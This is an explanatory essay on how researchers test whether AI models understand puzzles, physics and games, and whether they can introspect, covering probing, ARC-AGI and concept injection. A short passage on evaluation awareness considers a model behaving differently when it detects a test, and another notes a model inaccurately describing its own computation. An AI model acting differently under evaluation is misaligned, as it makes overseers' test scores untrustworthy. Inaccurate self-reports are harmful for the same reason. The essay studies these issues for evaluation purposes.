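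In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that limits on answer length mattered less, but the models still struggled at around eight disks. Models succeeded on solvable river crossings even with more than 100 pairs. The earlier collapse on river crossings was therefore largely a fault of the test, while the failures on the tower at least partly reflected the models' own limits.

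A real failure on a long puzzle may still not be a failure of understanding. The scoring required every move to be right, so small slips add up. If a system makes each move correctly with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is

*q*^(2ⁿ − 1)

If a model has an independent probability *q* = 99.9% of getting each move right, its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi without an error is about 97% for 5 disks but only 36% for 10. With *q* = 99%, the chance is 73% for 5 disks and practically zero for 10. A constant error rate per move can therefore look like a sudden collapse in ability as disks are added. This is another case where performance can differ from competence. A program that prints the right moves is better evidence of competence than an error-free list of a thousand moves, but it isn't conclusive, because the model could have memorized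 the standard solution, which appears in many programming textbooks.

### New rules in every puzzle: ARC-AGI

Textbook solutions are less of a problem if every puzzle has its own rule. François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles this way in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished skill at a task from intelligence, which he defined as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. A developer can give a system skill at one task with enough practice data or built-in knowledge, so a chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to learn a simple card game.

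A typical puzzle in the original set shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same rule turns one grid into the other, for example by filling in every enclosed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles draw only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that specialist knowledge gives little advantage.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games. The system gets no instructions and has to discover what its actions do and what the goal is. The score also depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. According to the foundation, people can solve all the games, but the best score by a leading model at release was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

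In September, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's context-management features. These features control what information from earlier in a long task stays available to the model. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare the model with others.

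Both scores are for the same model, so the 37-point difference can't come from what it had learned in training. The model may have lost track of earlier discoveries under the standard harness, in which case 62.7% understates its ability to work out the rules. Alternatively, OpenAI's features may have helped determine what was important. Testing the same features on quite different tasks would help show whether they are a general form of memory or mainly suit these games.

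Either score is strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models can't learn unfamiliar rules. The scores support a claim of understanding to the extent that reaching the goal in few actions requires grasping how each game works. They are weaker evidence about whether the model could use that knowledge in other ways, such as to predict what would happen if a rule changed halfway through.

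They also don't establish how efficiently the model learned in Chollet's sense, which accounts for all the experience a system brings to the test. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would need to learn less from each new one. OpenAI describes the benchmark as saturated, but the ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

A correct answer to an ARC puzzle does not show which rule produced it. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues investigated this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). They used simpler puzzles of the same type, each built around a concept such as inside and outside. They asked models for both the finished grid and the rule in words, then judged whether the rule was the intended one.

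When the models received the grids as text, some matched people's accuracy, but their stated rules relied on superficial features more often than people's did. With images, accuracy fell sharply. Many of the stated rules still captured the intended idea, but the models failed to apply them correctly. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to find the intended rule in text and understated it in images.

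This evidence depends on the models' own explanations, but a further puzzle could check them. Suppose the intended rule is to keep the largest shape, but the largest shape in every example happens to be blue. A model that has learned to keep the blue shape will still get every example right. A new grid with a small blue shape and a large red one would show which rule the model had learned, without relying on its explanation.

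## Testing understanding through new learning and internal representations

Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so every learner has to favour some kinds of rule over others. This preference is its inductive bias. For instance, after seeing the same examples, one model may learn to keep the blue shape and another to keep the largest shape. Evaluators can therefore test for structural understanding by teaching a model something new from a few examples and seeing how it generalises. They can also look for the structure in the model's internal activity.

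### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of the first kind for foundation models, which developers train on a large body of data and then adapt to other tasks. The test compares a foundation model with a world model that the evaluator specifies. The world model consists of a set of states and a mapping φ, which assigns a state φ(*x*) to every input *x*, and correct outputs depend only on that state.

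In their simplest case, an agent moves along a line with five positions. It starts in position 1, and each move takes it one step right (R), one step left (L) or nowhere. It can't go left from position 1 or right from position 5. The inputs are sequences of moves, and the state is the position where a sequence ends. "R" ends in position 2, and so does "R R L". The test has five steps:

1. Train a model to predict the next move in a large number of sequences. This is its pretraining.
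2. Give each position a label, 0 or 1, at random. Make a small dataset of 100 sequences, each with the label of its final position.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this dataset, which means training it a little further.
4. Ask the copy to label other sequences.
5. Repeat with 100 datasets, each with new random labels, and compare the answers.

If position 2 has the label 1 in one dataset, a model that generalises by position should give a 1 to both "R" and "R R L". If the label is 0 in the next dataset, it should give both a 0. The probe measures which inputs the model treats alike. It doesn't mark single answers as right or wrong, because a small dataset may fit several answers.

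Let *m*(*x*) be the label a model gives to input *x* after learning from a dataset. The two measures are probabilities over all the datasets and pairs of inputs:

R-IB = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′), given that φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′))

D-IB = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′), given that φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′))

R-IB measures whether the model respects states by treating inputs in the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes inputs in different states. The random labels of positions 2 and 3 match half the time, so even a perfect learner will give "R" and "R R" the same label that often. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The table shows this calculation for three imaginary learners.

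| How the learner labels new sequences | "R" and "R R L" get the same label | "R" and "R R" get the same label | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By final position | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| By a separate guess for each sequence | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| With one label for every sequence | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

Only the learner that uses positions does well on both measures.

### Results on the line and in Othello

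Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a row of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter much of the board. Here the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.

The researchers tested five model designs, including the transformer, which underlies most language models, and older recurrent networks (RNNs and LSTMs), which read a sequence one step at a time. In each cell, the first number is for a model without pretraining and the second is for a pretrained model.

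| Design | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

After pretraining, each model's top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time in Othello and always on the line. The line is an easy test of legality because staying put is allowed everywhere. Yet none of the models came close to 1 on both measures in Othello, and the transformer was no better at respecting the state of the board than one that had not been trained on any games.

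Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were grouping states by which moves they allow. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow all three moves, whereas position 1 rules out L and position 5 rules out R. A model that only has to predict the next move gains little by distinguishing the middle three. The results fit this explanation. In Othello, the transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. Every model design showed a gap in the same direction on both tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to predict the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves exactly right.

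This merging is only partial. After "R", an L leads to position 1, where a second L is illegal, but after "R R", an L leads to position 2, where a second L is legal. A recurrent network that kept no record of the difference between positions 2 and 3 would soon make errors.

Vafa and colleagues also claim that models with better probe scores learn new tasks better. They tested this with tasks that depended on the Othello board, such as judging which colour has more discs. They combined the two measures in the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and reported its correlations with success as between 0.46 and 0.97, but without their signs. The scores in the paper give correlations with accuracy of almost exactly the reported size, but negative. The RNN without pretraining had by far the highest ratio because it treated nearly every sequence as unrelated to the rest, and it was among the worst at the new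 tasks.

Pretraining improved accuracy on every new task for every design. The transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs rose from 75.4% to 95.6%. The transformer had evidently learned something useful about the board, even though its probe scores had not improved.

### The orbit experiment

Kepler's laws describe the orbits of planets, and Newton's laws explain those orbits in terms of forces. The paper's best-known experiment tests whether a model that predicts orbits has learned anything about these forces.

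They simulated 10 million sequences, each recording the positions of up to ten planets around a star, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² > 0.9999).

In the probe that followed, the outputs in the small datasets were now numbers calculated from the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the state in Newton's theory. The model often generalised similarly for orbits in very different states, and differently for orbits in similar states.

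The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the force itself. According to Newton, the force between a star of mass *M* and a planet of mass *m* at distance *r* is

*F* = *G* × *M* × *m* / *r*²

For our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one sample, the force varied as cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the two masses. For comparison, they used a very simple method that was given the true state and looked up the two most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions all five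 times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are good evidence that the model had not learned the inverse-square law, but weaker evidence that it had learned five other laws. One fine-tuned model made all the predictions, and a formula search always returns a formula, even when the numbers are mostly error.

### Whether the inputs reveal the masses

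The strength of the force may have been partly impossible to predict. A planet ten times as heavy as the Earth, starting from the same place at the same speed, would follow almost the same orbit, but the force on it would be ten times as great. A model given only positions can work out the star's mass from the size and period of an orbit, but not the planet's. The star's slight movement would in principle reveal the planet's mass, but the planets in the simulation had at most 1/500 of their star's mass, and Vafa and colleagues describe the star's movement as negligible. The comparison method, by contrast, was given the masses.

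Several details of the experiments address much of this objection. For the solar system, the researchers scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass, and the model still did badly. When they tested force strength, they included two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data. These are enough to determine the unknown constant, although the model has to connect them with the right system later.

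They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, with positions measured from the pair's centre of mass. The bodies' distances from that centre give the ratio of their masses (*m*₁ × *r*₁ = *m*₂ × *r*₂), and the size and period of the orbit give the total, so both masses were recoverable in principle. The model again did poorly on the probe, and the formula search returned a force proportional to *m*₁/*e*ʳ. The missing masses make the main experiment's results on the strength of the force harder to interpret, but they don't explain the whole failure.

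### The same test on language models

The orbit model is small and was trained only on coordinates, whereas large language models are trained on a great deal of text about physics. In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the leading models of mid-2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet from each of five solar systems, along with the true strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the rest. The prompt described the orbit but called the force values "outcomes" and did not mention force.

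Within one system, the masses are constant, so the law reduces to *F* = *k*/*r*², and a single labelled point is enough to calculate *k*. In the published example, the outcome is 0.00002908 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01), so *r*² is about 728 and *k* is about 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), *r*² is about 657, so the answer should be about 0.0000323.

Most of the models' predictions were poor. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law, so this resembles the gap between defining a concept and using it, but the models also had to identify which concept applied. The test was small, and each model had to write out 450 numbers for each system. Telling the models that the outcomes were forces would show whether they had failed to identify the law or to calculate with it. The researchers didn't run the full probe on these models, because they could not fine-tune them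 and repeating the test on many datasets would have been expensive.

Many scientific models are specialised, like the one trained on orbits. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that researchers already use predictive systems to study untested chemical compounds and the folding of unknown proteins. Vafa hopes that testing such a system on cases where people know the underlying reality can show how far to trust it on cases where they don't.

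### Whether fine-tuning shows what a model has learned

A model might contain the right structure and still fail to use it when it learns something new. Park (2026) found evidence of this in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. Park trained a transformer on seven kinds of question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The cities were identified only by code numbers, and the model never saw a coordinate, but a simple analysis of its internal activity revealed a recognisable map of the world.

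Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Training on angle questions also made the model much better at the other kinds of question about these cities, but after training on distance questions, it could use the cities only for distances. The same model, with the same map, therefore passed or failed depending on the task used to teach it. Possible reasons are that the map was less unified than it looked or that fine-tuning changed the wrong parts of the model.

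The probe scores depend on the fine-tuning procedure. With 10 examples per dataset, the Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36. With 500 examples, they were 0.58 and 0.85. Comparing models under the same procedure is therefore more informative than any single score.

Vafa and colleagues can reply that they set out to measure how a model learns, not what it contains. People use foundation models by adapting them, so structure that doesn't help with adaptation is of little use. This is a fair defence of the probe, but it means a low score shows only that the structure didn't guide this kind of learning.

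Models that represent a task more accurately often learn better from further training. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes an experiment with cube puzzles in which the researchers varied the pretraining and kept two later training stages the same. The more accurately they could read the state of the cube from the model, the better it performed after those stages. Since longer pretraining could improve both, this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

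### Kepler's ellipses in place of Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure on orbits. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, and the model started with a random list of numbers for each one, so it had to learn, for example, that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the published model had only partly learned this. The best straight-line fit between its internal numbers and the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. They argue that a model with such a poor map of the coordinates can't calculate distances, let alone forces. They concede that it might store a better map in a less direct form, which seems likely given how accurately it predicted positions.

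They then trained their own models on the coordinates themselves, adding random noise so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many earlier positions each model was given. With 100 positions, they could read the shape of the planet's ellipse from the model's internal activity almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

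The reason lies in the physics. Over a short interval Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line. A model given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse and follow it. Fitting an ellipse also predicted better, so training a model to predict does not favor using forces.

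This changes what the original result means. A model may fail a test for Newton's structure because it has learned Kepler's, which is also a real structure rather than a collection of unrelated rules. The inductive bias probe can't detect Kepler's structure unless the evaluator thinks to test for it. Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in models they had trained themselves, so we still don't know whether the original model had learned Kepler's structure.

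Liu and colleagues' evidence for forces is also weaker than it looks. Rearranging the formula gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. A model that has the last two positions and predicts the next one accurately will therefore usually contain the force in readable form, even if it doesn't use the force for anything else. Liu and colleagues didn't check whether their two-position model would use forces to learn a new task. Builders can also put more of the physics into a model from the start. Vafa and colleagues note that Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation in 2023 with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

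### Reading a state and changing it

The method that Liu and colleagues used is called probing, and it differs from the inductive bias probe because it involves no new learning by the model. As a neural network processes an input, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record them for many inputs whose state they know, then train a small separate program, the probe, to predict the state from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

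score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

A positive score might mean that a square on a board is occupied, and a negative score that it isn't.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts the classic example of testing a model's internal representations. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They left out every game that followed from one of the opening moves, about a quarter of the possible games, and the model still chose legal moves in those games. Linear probes of the model's activations did badly at identifying black and white discs, but a more complex probe could read the board with an error rate as low as 1.7%. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that linear probes worked almost perfectly if they looked for "mine" and "yours"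 instead of black and white, because the model represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

Reading a state from a model doesn't show that the model uses it. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board on its own from any good record of the moves. Simple probes make this less likely but can't rule it out. Beckmann and Queloz mention climate models, which may have no variable for the jet stream even though an informed observer could find it in the numbers.

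To test whether a model uses the information, researchers change it. Suppose a model of the five-position line has read "R R L", and a probe shows position 2. The researchers alter the activations until the probe shows position 1. If the model relies on this information, it should now treat L as illegal. A change from position 2 to position 3 would be a poor test, since both allow the same moves. (Similar interventions can test a model's reports about itself.)

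Both groups flipped or erased a disc in Othello-GPT's internal record of the board, and the model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is strong evidence that the model used the record to choose moves.

The evidence that Othello-GPT uses an internal board doesn't contradict the low scores on the inductive bias probe. A model can use a board to find legal moves without using it to learn how to label games. The two results also come from separately trained models. Nanda and colleagues found that, even when choosing moves, Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on the board towards the end of a game, when simpler rules may be enough. Later work found many narrow rules inside the model, including one that updated certain squares only after a move to A4 with particular neighbouring squares occupied.

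### From concepts to principles

Beckmann and Queloz use such findings to argue that language models have some real understanding. They distinguish three levels:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. When they raised it to ten times its usual maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.
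- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, and can keep track of facts as they change. Othello-GPT's board is their main example.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them.

Their main example of the third level is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, much as a clock starts over after 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The model first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. Much later in training, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

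The researchers found that the model had learned to add by treating each number as an angle. On a circle divided into 113 parts, 55 is about 175.2 degrees and 71 is about 226.2 degrees. Their sum is 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13. By disabling this mechanism, and then everything except it, at different points in training, they could track how it replaced memorised answers.

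This is one of the clearest demonstrations so far of structure inside a network. The mechanism works for every pair of numbers, including pairs absent from the training data. But 113 is built into it, so it can't be used to find sums on a circle of 114. Judged by the range of "what if" questions it can answer, this is a thorough understanding of a very narrow domain.

### Shared structure and partial rules in large models

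Large models are harder to analyse, and the evidence about them is more mixed. Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that models trained on text and models trained on images develop increasingly similar internal representations as they improve. Kim sees this as a sign of shared structure. If two such models represent things in similar ways, the most likely explanation is that the world constrains them both. Kim also reports a 2026 correction by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, who found that the size of a network can distort the usual measures of similarity. After they adjusted for this, much of the overall similarity disappeared, but items that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be neighbours in another.

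Park's city experiments support part of this explanation under controlled conditions. Models trained on two or three kinds of question developed representations more similar to each other than models trained on one kind did, even when they had no kind of question in common. Training on varied tasks seems to lead models to represent the structure the tasks share. That could help explain why the orbit model, trained on only one task, did so badly at others, although nobody has tested this on orbits.

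Other work has found that a model can use many separate mechanisms to answer a single question. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is near 92, while others work out that it ends in 95 or in 5. Together they give 95. This is a general method, even if it looks like a collection of tricks, because an estimate that is off by less than 5 and a correct last digit always determine the sum. Whether partial rules amount to understanding seems to depend less on their number than on whether they combine to give the right answer in every case in the domain.

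Beckmann and Queloz call a model's mechanisms a "motley mix" and compare them to a committee whose members vary widely in expertise. They cite a 2025 study by Jack Merullo and colleagues that tried to separate these mechanisms by identifying which parts of a model matter for many inputs and which matter for only a few. Removing the latter made the model much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning. Memorised answers and reusable structure can therefore coexist in one model, and researchers can partly separate them.

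In experiments on syllogisms, researchers found that models had a mechanism that followed the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms, which responded to how plausible the statements were, sometimes overruled it. The models were less willing to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than one about apples being fruit. Evaluators can test which mechanism prevails by using arguments where logic and plausibility lead to different answers, either invalid arguments with believable conclusions or valid ones with absurd conclusions.

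## What self-awareness means in a test of an AI system

Tests of self-awareness examine what a system has learned about itself, while tests of understanding examine what it has learned about a subject, such as the orbits of planets. Self-awareness covers several kinds of knowledge, and a system can have one without the others.

*AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews research under four headings: metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness (of other agents) and situational awareness (of the surrounding environment). It treats all four as measurable abilities and sets consciousness aside. Its "self-awareness" category includes both a system's identity and the limits of its knowledge. These need different tests, so the table uses finer categories.

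| Kind | What the system knows | Example of a test question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Facts about itself | Which company trained you? | Look up the facts |
| Self-location | Which system it is and what situation it is in | Is this conversation a test or real use? | Compare with the actual situation |
| Introspection | Its current internal states, known from the inside | Has anyone just altered your internal activity? | Compare with a record of the alteration |
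| Competence self-knowledge | Which tasks it can do | Will you answer this question correctly? | Mark its answer |
| Conscious experience | What its states feel like, if they feel like anything | Is anything unpleasant for you? | No agreed method |

### Self-location and evaluation awareness

In 1979, the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag. Eventually he realised he was that shopper. He had known that someone was making a mess, but he fixed his bag only once he knew it was him.

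A language model could similarly have self-knowledge but fail to locate itself. Suppose a model called Heron has read documents saying that Heron must answer medical questions in French. If someone asks what Heron should do with a medical question, the model gives the right rule. It may still answer a medical question in English, because nothing connects its knowledge about Heron with its own behaviour.

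Evaluation awareness is a model's knowledge that it is taking a test. A model without this knowledge could still sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, if it didn't apply the distinction to the conversation it is having. *AwarenessBench* shows a model some text and asks whether its answer would probably be used to evaluate its capabilities. Such questions can measure how well a model recognises tests, as long as the set includes enough real conversations that a model can't succeed by always saying yes.

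A model that detects it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. Its scores become misleading only if it behaves differently. Asking the model whether it is being tested doesn't show whether its behaviour changes, so evaluators have to compare its behaviour on prompts that differ only in the cues that suggest a test.

### Knowing one's description but not one's limits

Suppose a model's maker describes it as good at reading charts, and the model repeats this when asked about its abilities. A user shows it a chart with two vertical axes and asks whether it can read the value for 2019. The model says yes, then reads the value from the wrong axis. The maker's description may be accurate on average, but the user needed to know about this chart. A model with no information about its maker could still have learned which charts it tends to misread.

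People can show a similar split. Li and colleagues mention anosognosia, a lack of awareness of one's own illness, which Joseph Babinski described in 1914 in stroke patients who did not recognise that their left side was paralysed. Someone with this condition can know their name and history and still be wrong about whether they can lift an arm.

### What makes a self-report introspective

A model trained on human writing has read many descriptions of inner life, so it can produce convincing ones whether or not they are true of it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four criteria for a report that shows introspection. Take a model that says it is thinking about the sea:

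- **Accuracy:** the report is true.
- **Grounding:** the report depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different report. "I am a transformer-based language model" may be accurate but ungrounded, because the model learned to say it in training.
- **Internality:** the influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that has just written six sentences about the sea could infer its state by reading them.
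- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers the state before reporting it. Otherwise it might begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then say "the sea" only because something is pushing it towards that word.

Many self-reports fail the first criterion. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining separate mechanisms, but when Anthropic's researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

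Philosophers disagree about whether the fourth criterion belongs in the definition. Some say people know their own minds through an inner sense or higher-order thoughts about their mental states. Others say people infer their own mental states the way they infer other people's, or answer "do I believe this?" by considering whether the claim is true. A model could meet the inferential view's standard fairly easily. The main experiments test for something stronger by comparing a model with an outside observer or by changing its internal state.

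### The privileged-access test

If a model can observe itself from the inside, it should predict its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on questions about its own answers.
2. Fine-tune a different model on the same facts about the first one.
3. Ask both to predict the first model's answers to new kinds of prompt.

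The questions concern a property of the answer, because a model asked for the answer itself could simply give it. For example, the researchers might show a model a list of animals and ask what the second character of its answer would be if it had to name the next one. To answer correctly, the model has to settle on an animal without writing it down and then pick out the second character. The researchers didn't let the models write out any reasoning first.

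| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one of them being more capable overall. Extra training data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

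Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions of its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they were not based only on what it had learned about its old behaviour.

The ability was limited. Even after the special training, the models got about half of their predictions wrong, and before it they did little better than always guessing the most common answer. They failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about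 Llama with 76.5%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by computing the answer internally and then working out its property. This would explain why they have trouble with stories, which are too long to compute in one step. It also means that the ability can be separate from competence self-knowledge. For example, a model may correctly predict that it will answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, without recognising that this answer is wrong.

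### What the comparison leaves open

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than another model does because the two have different training data or inductive biases. Suppose a near-twin of GPT-4o, trained separately on the same data, predicted GPT-4o as well as GPT-4o predicts itself. Similarity would then explain GPT-4o's advantage over other models, since the twin has no access to GPT-4o's internal states. Comparisons between unrelated models can't rule out this explanation.

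An outsider can also judge a model as accurately as the model judges itself when the evidence is visible in the output. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) uses sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model writes a sentence and judges whether its temperature was high or low, and other models judge the same sentence. A strange sentence suggests a high temperature to any reader. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models.

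Recent results point in both directions:

| Study | What the model predicts or explains | Did self-access help? |
|---|---|---|
| *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* | Its own computations, after fine-tuning | Yes, even against more capable models |
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Its behaviour, through explanations that help others predict it | Yes, in every model family tested |
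| *Would this change your answer?* | Whether changes to a prompt would affect its answer, after fine-tuning | No |
| *Strangers to Themselves* | How often it behaves in certain ways | No |

In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models received a record of their own past behaviour and predicted how they would behave in further tests. The correlation between predictions and results was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4 acting as an outside analyst with the same records. Models also did no better with their own record than with another model's, so any useful information they had came from the record.

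*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used the same comparison as Binder and colleagues with two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training improved their predictions a lot, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. By contrast, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model had an advantage over other models in explaining itself on three types of explanation, including which parts of an input affected the output.

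*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than an outsider's explanations did. Access to written reasoning may explain some of this advantage, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning, showed it too. However, the outside explainers all came from other model families, so similarity could again explain part of the advantage.

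The size of the task may explain some of the disagreement. A model can compute a one-word answer internally before describing it, but it can't run through hundreds of future conversations to find out how often it will behave a certain way. Task size doesn't explain every result, since *Would this change your answer?* also asked about single answers. But the difference suggests that success at predicting the second letter of a word is poor evidence that a model can predict how it will behave over a long task.

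### The concept-injection test

Lindsey used a more direct method, which resembles changing the board inside Othello-GPT. To get a pattern of activity for a word, he recorded a model's activations when it received the request "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject such a pattern, asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about, and on some trials added the pattern:

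altered activations = original activations + strength × pattern

A success had to meet strict conditions. The model had to say that it noticed something, name the right concept, notice the injection before mentioning the word, and write coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and position, about two-thirds of the way through the network. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. (With a sample of that size, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3%.)

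After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm, so the pattern had influenced its words without producing a correct report. Other versions of the Claude models, trained to avoid refusals, sometimes raised many false alarms. The pretrained models that Lindsey tested, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, showed no net ability to detect injections.

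An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model didn't answer yes more often. The model might also claim to detect a thought because this lets it mention the word. So Lindsey told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It could then mention the word either way, but it still detected 18% of the injections.

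The wording of the question mattered more. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 responses with an injection suggested that the model had identified the concept. The striking result therefore depends partly on telling the model what to look for.

A further experiment tested whether models use such information when they are not asked to introspect. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional when he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations just before the word. It apparently judged its intentions partly by its earlier internal activity, including activity that Lindsey had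 planted.

### Whether the model detects the injection or just something unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that concept injection tests access to internal states, but they dispute what the model detects. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is happening" were true on exactly the same trials, so a model that detected only that something was unusual would have given the same answers.

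Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without injection. Four open-weight models (models whose parameters are public) often reported an injection on these trials, even when explicitly told to distinguish prompting from injection. The researchers conclude that the models were detecting anomalies in general. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so Opus 4.1 might have done better.

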